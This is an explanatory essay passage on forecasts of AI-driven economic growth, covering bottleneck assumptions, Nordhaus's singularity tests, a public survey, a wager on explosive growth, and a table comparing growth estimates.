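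For the whole economy to grow quickly, people must also keep spending a large share of their money on machine-made goods. Suppose these goods account for 40 per cent of spending and their output grows by 30 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. The economy then grows by about 12.6 per cent. If the goods become so cheap that they account for only 10 per cent of spending, the economy grows by 3.9 per cent, even though machines are improving as fast as before. Moll and Imas expect demand to shift towards scarce physical goods, work too messy to automate, and services that people want from other people.

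The best reply is that machines could keep moving into new areas of spending as the old ones shrank. GATE includes this kind of bottleneck and still produces fast growth, but only because automation continues. If humans still had to provide some services that people valued highly, growth would slow a great deal.

The third assumption is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest enough to produce it. Demand could collapse if workers lost their incomes, as in the earlier island economy example, but a machine sector that bought machines for itself would avoid much of that problem.

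Moll and Imas also assume in the fast-growth case that AI-caused cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value. Such incidents would have to be enormous to cancel an acceleration on their own. If the economy would otherwise grow by 15 per cent, they would have to destroy more than 4 per cent of output, or about $1.5 trillion in the United States, to bring growth below 10 per cent. Losing the same fraction the next year would not lower growth again. A more plausible danger is that a few serious attacks would make firms afraid to give AI access to important systems, which would slow adoption.

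The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology grow explosively. There is good reason to doubt this in fields other than software and mathematics, because experiments take time. But fast economic growth doesn't strictly require it. The extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent growth with hardly any extra innovation, and a machine sector that built itself could grow quickly with today's technology. If AI did speed up research across the economy, growth could be much higher, and the simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years.

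If one of these five conditions held, the others would become more likely, because AI good enough to automate office work quickly would probably also help with research and attract investment. Listing the conditions separately can therefore make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time, but the links between them would probably make that chance higher.

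In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that many economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. The leading economy normally has nobody to copy. But if AI pushed the technological frontier far ahead of what firms used, even American firms could grow by catching up, as followers do in the Nelson and Phelps model, as long as they absorbed the new methods quickly.

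Moll has bet money on slower growth, on terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American GDP per person will rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. These stakes make the bet fair if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent, so MacAskill's side must think the chance is higher than that and Moll's side must think it is lower. Moll's side would still win if growth reached 4 to 5 per cent, which is more than double the usual pace.

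### Would the statistics give a warning?

The Yale economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for whether an economy is approaching a singularity. In his model, growth explodes if ever-cheaper computing can easily replace other inputs. Before that happens, productivity growth should speed up, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. People should also spend more of their income on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest. In 2021, he reported that most of the tests were negative, and that the trends that did point towards a singularity would take about a century to reach it.

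Newer American data look slightly more favourable to an acceleration. Productivity growth has risen since 2019, but only to its long-run average. Labour's share of income in businesses outside farming fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. This passes the test for capital's share, but labour's share had been falling for decades before generative AI. The data centre boom is also consistent with a shift towards computing capital. The surge in memory chip prices is less favourable, because Nordhaus's mechanism depends on computing continuing to get cheaper.

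The Federal Reserve (2026) has set out indicators for telling whether AI's effects are still limited to an investment boom or have begun to transform jobs and productivity. As of July, output and employment data showed few signs of a broad transformation, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI.

These indicators may not give much warning. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so ordinary statistics for 2026 can't show whether growth will reach 2.4 per cent or 15 per cent. A better early indicator would be the share of work that firms actually hand over to AI, because in the scenarios this has to change before GDP does.

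### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Public expectations vary widely. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. When Anthropic put the typical respondent's answers into the model, it gave a 2030 GDP 10 per cent higher than it would be without AI, somewhat above the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Thirty-nine per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 per cent said it never would be.

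In 2025, Potlogea and Ho described confident scepticism as the dominant view in economics. People in the AI industry often expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who mentions 30 per cent or more in an essay. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 per cent a year.

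The table compares these forecasts with the models' results. The first two rows give the addition to annual TFP growth, and the others give total growth.

| Forecast or scenario | Horizon | Automation assumed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years from 2024 | AI used for about 5% of tasks | Under 0.1 points extra |
| Aghion and Bunel, middle | 10 years from 2024 | AI used for 30% of tasks | 0.7 points extra |
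| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | AI used for 4% of tasks | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | AI used for 12% of tasks | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | AI used for 30% of tasks | 15.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, main simulation | 2075 | Past pattern continues | 2.5% |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | Next 10 to 15 years | Slower than AI's abilities would allow | 4–5% |
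| Potlogea and Ho, with obstacles | No fixed date | AI able to do 40% of tasks | 12% |
| Potlogea and Ho, standard | No fixed date | AI able to do 30% of tasks | Over 20% |
| Amodei | No fixed date | Not specified | 10–15% |
| Aschenbrenner | Decade from 2024 | Not specified | 30% or more |
| Douglas | 2030s | Not specified | 100% |

Growth estimates differ widely even when they assume AI works on the same share of tasks. Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate and the extreme scenario both assume 30 per cent, but AI adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth in the first and about 13 in the second. Part of the difference is that AI helps more with each task in the extreme scenario, which roughly doubles the TFP gain, from 6.8 to 13.4 per cent. Extra capital then raises the gain in GDP to 32 per cent.

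The rest depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A 32 per cent gain spread evenly over ten years would add about 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. If the same gain arrived in the three and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, it would add about 8 points a year on average and 13 in the fastest year. The assumed speed of adoption therefore matters about as much as everything else combined. American firms would have to multiply the share of work they do with AI by about 2.4 every year until 2030 to follow the extreme path.
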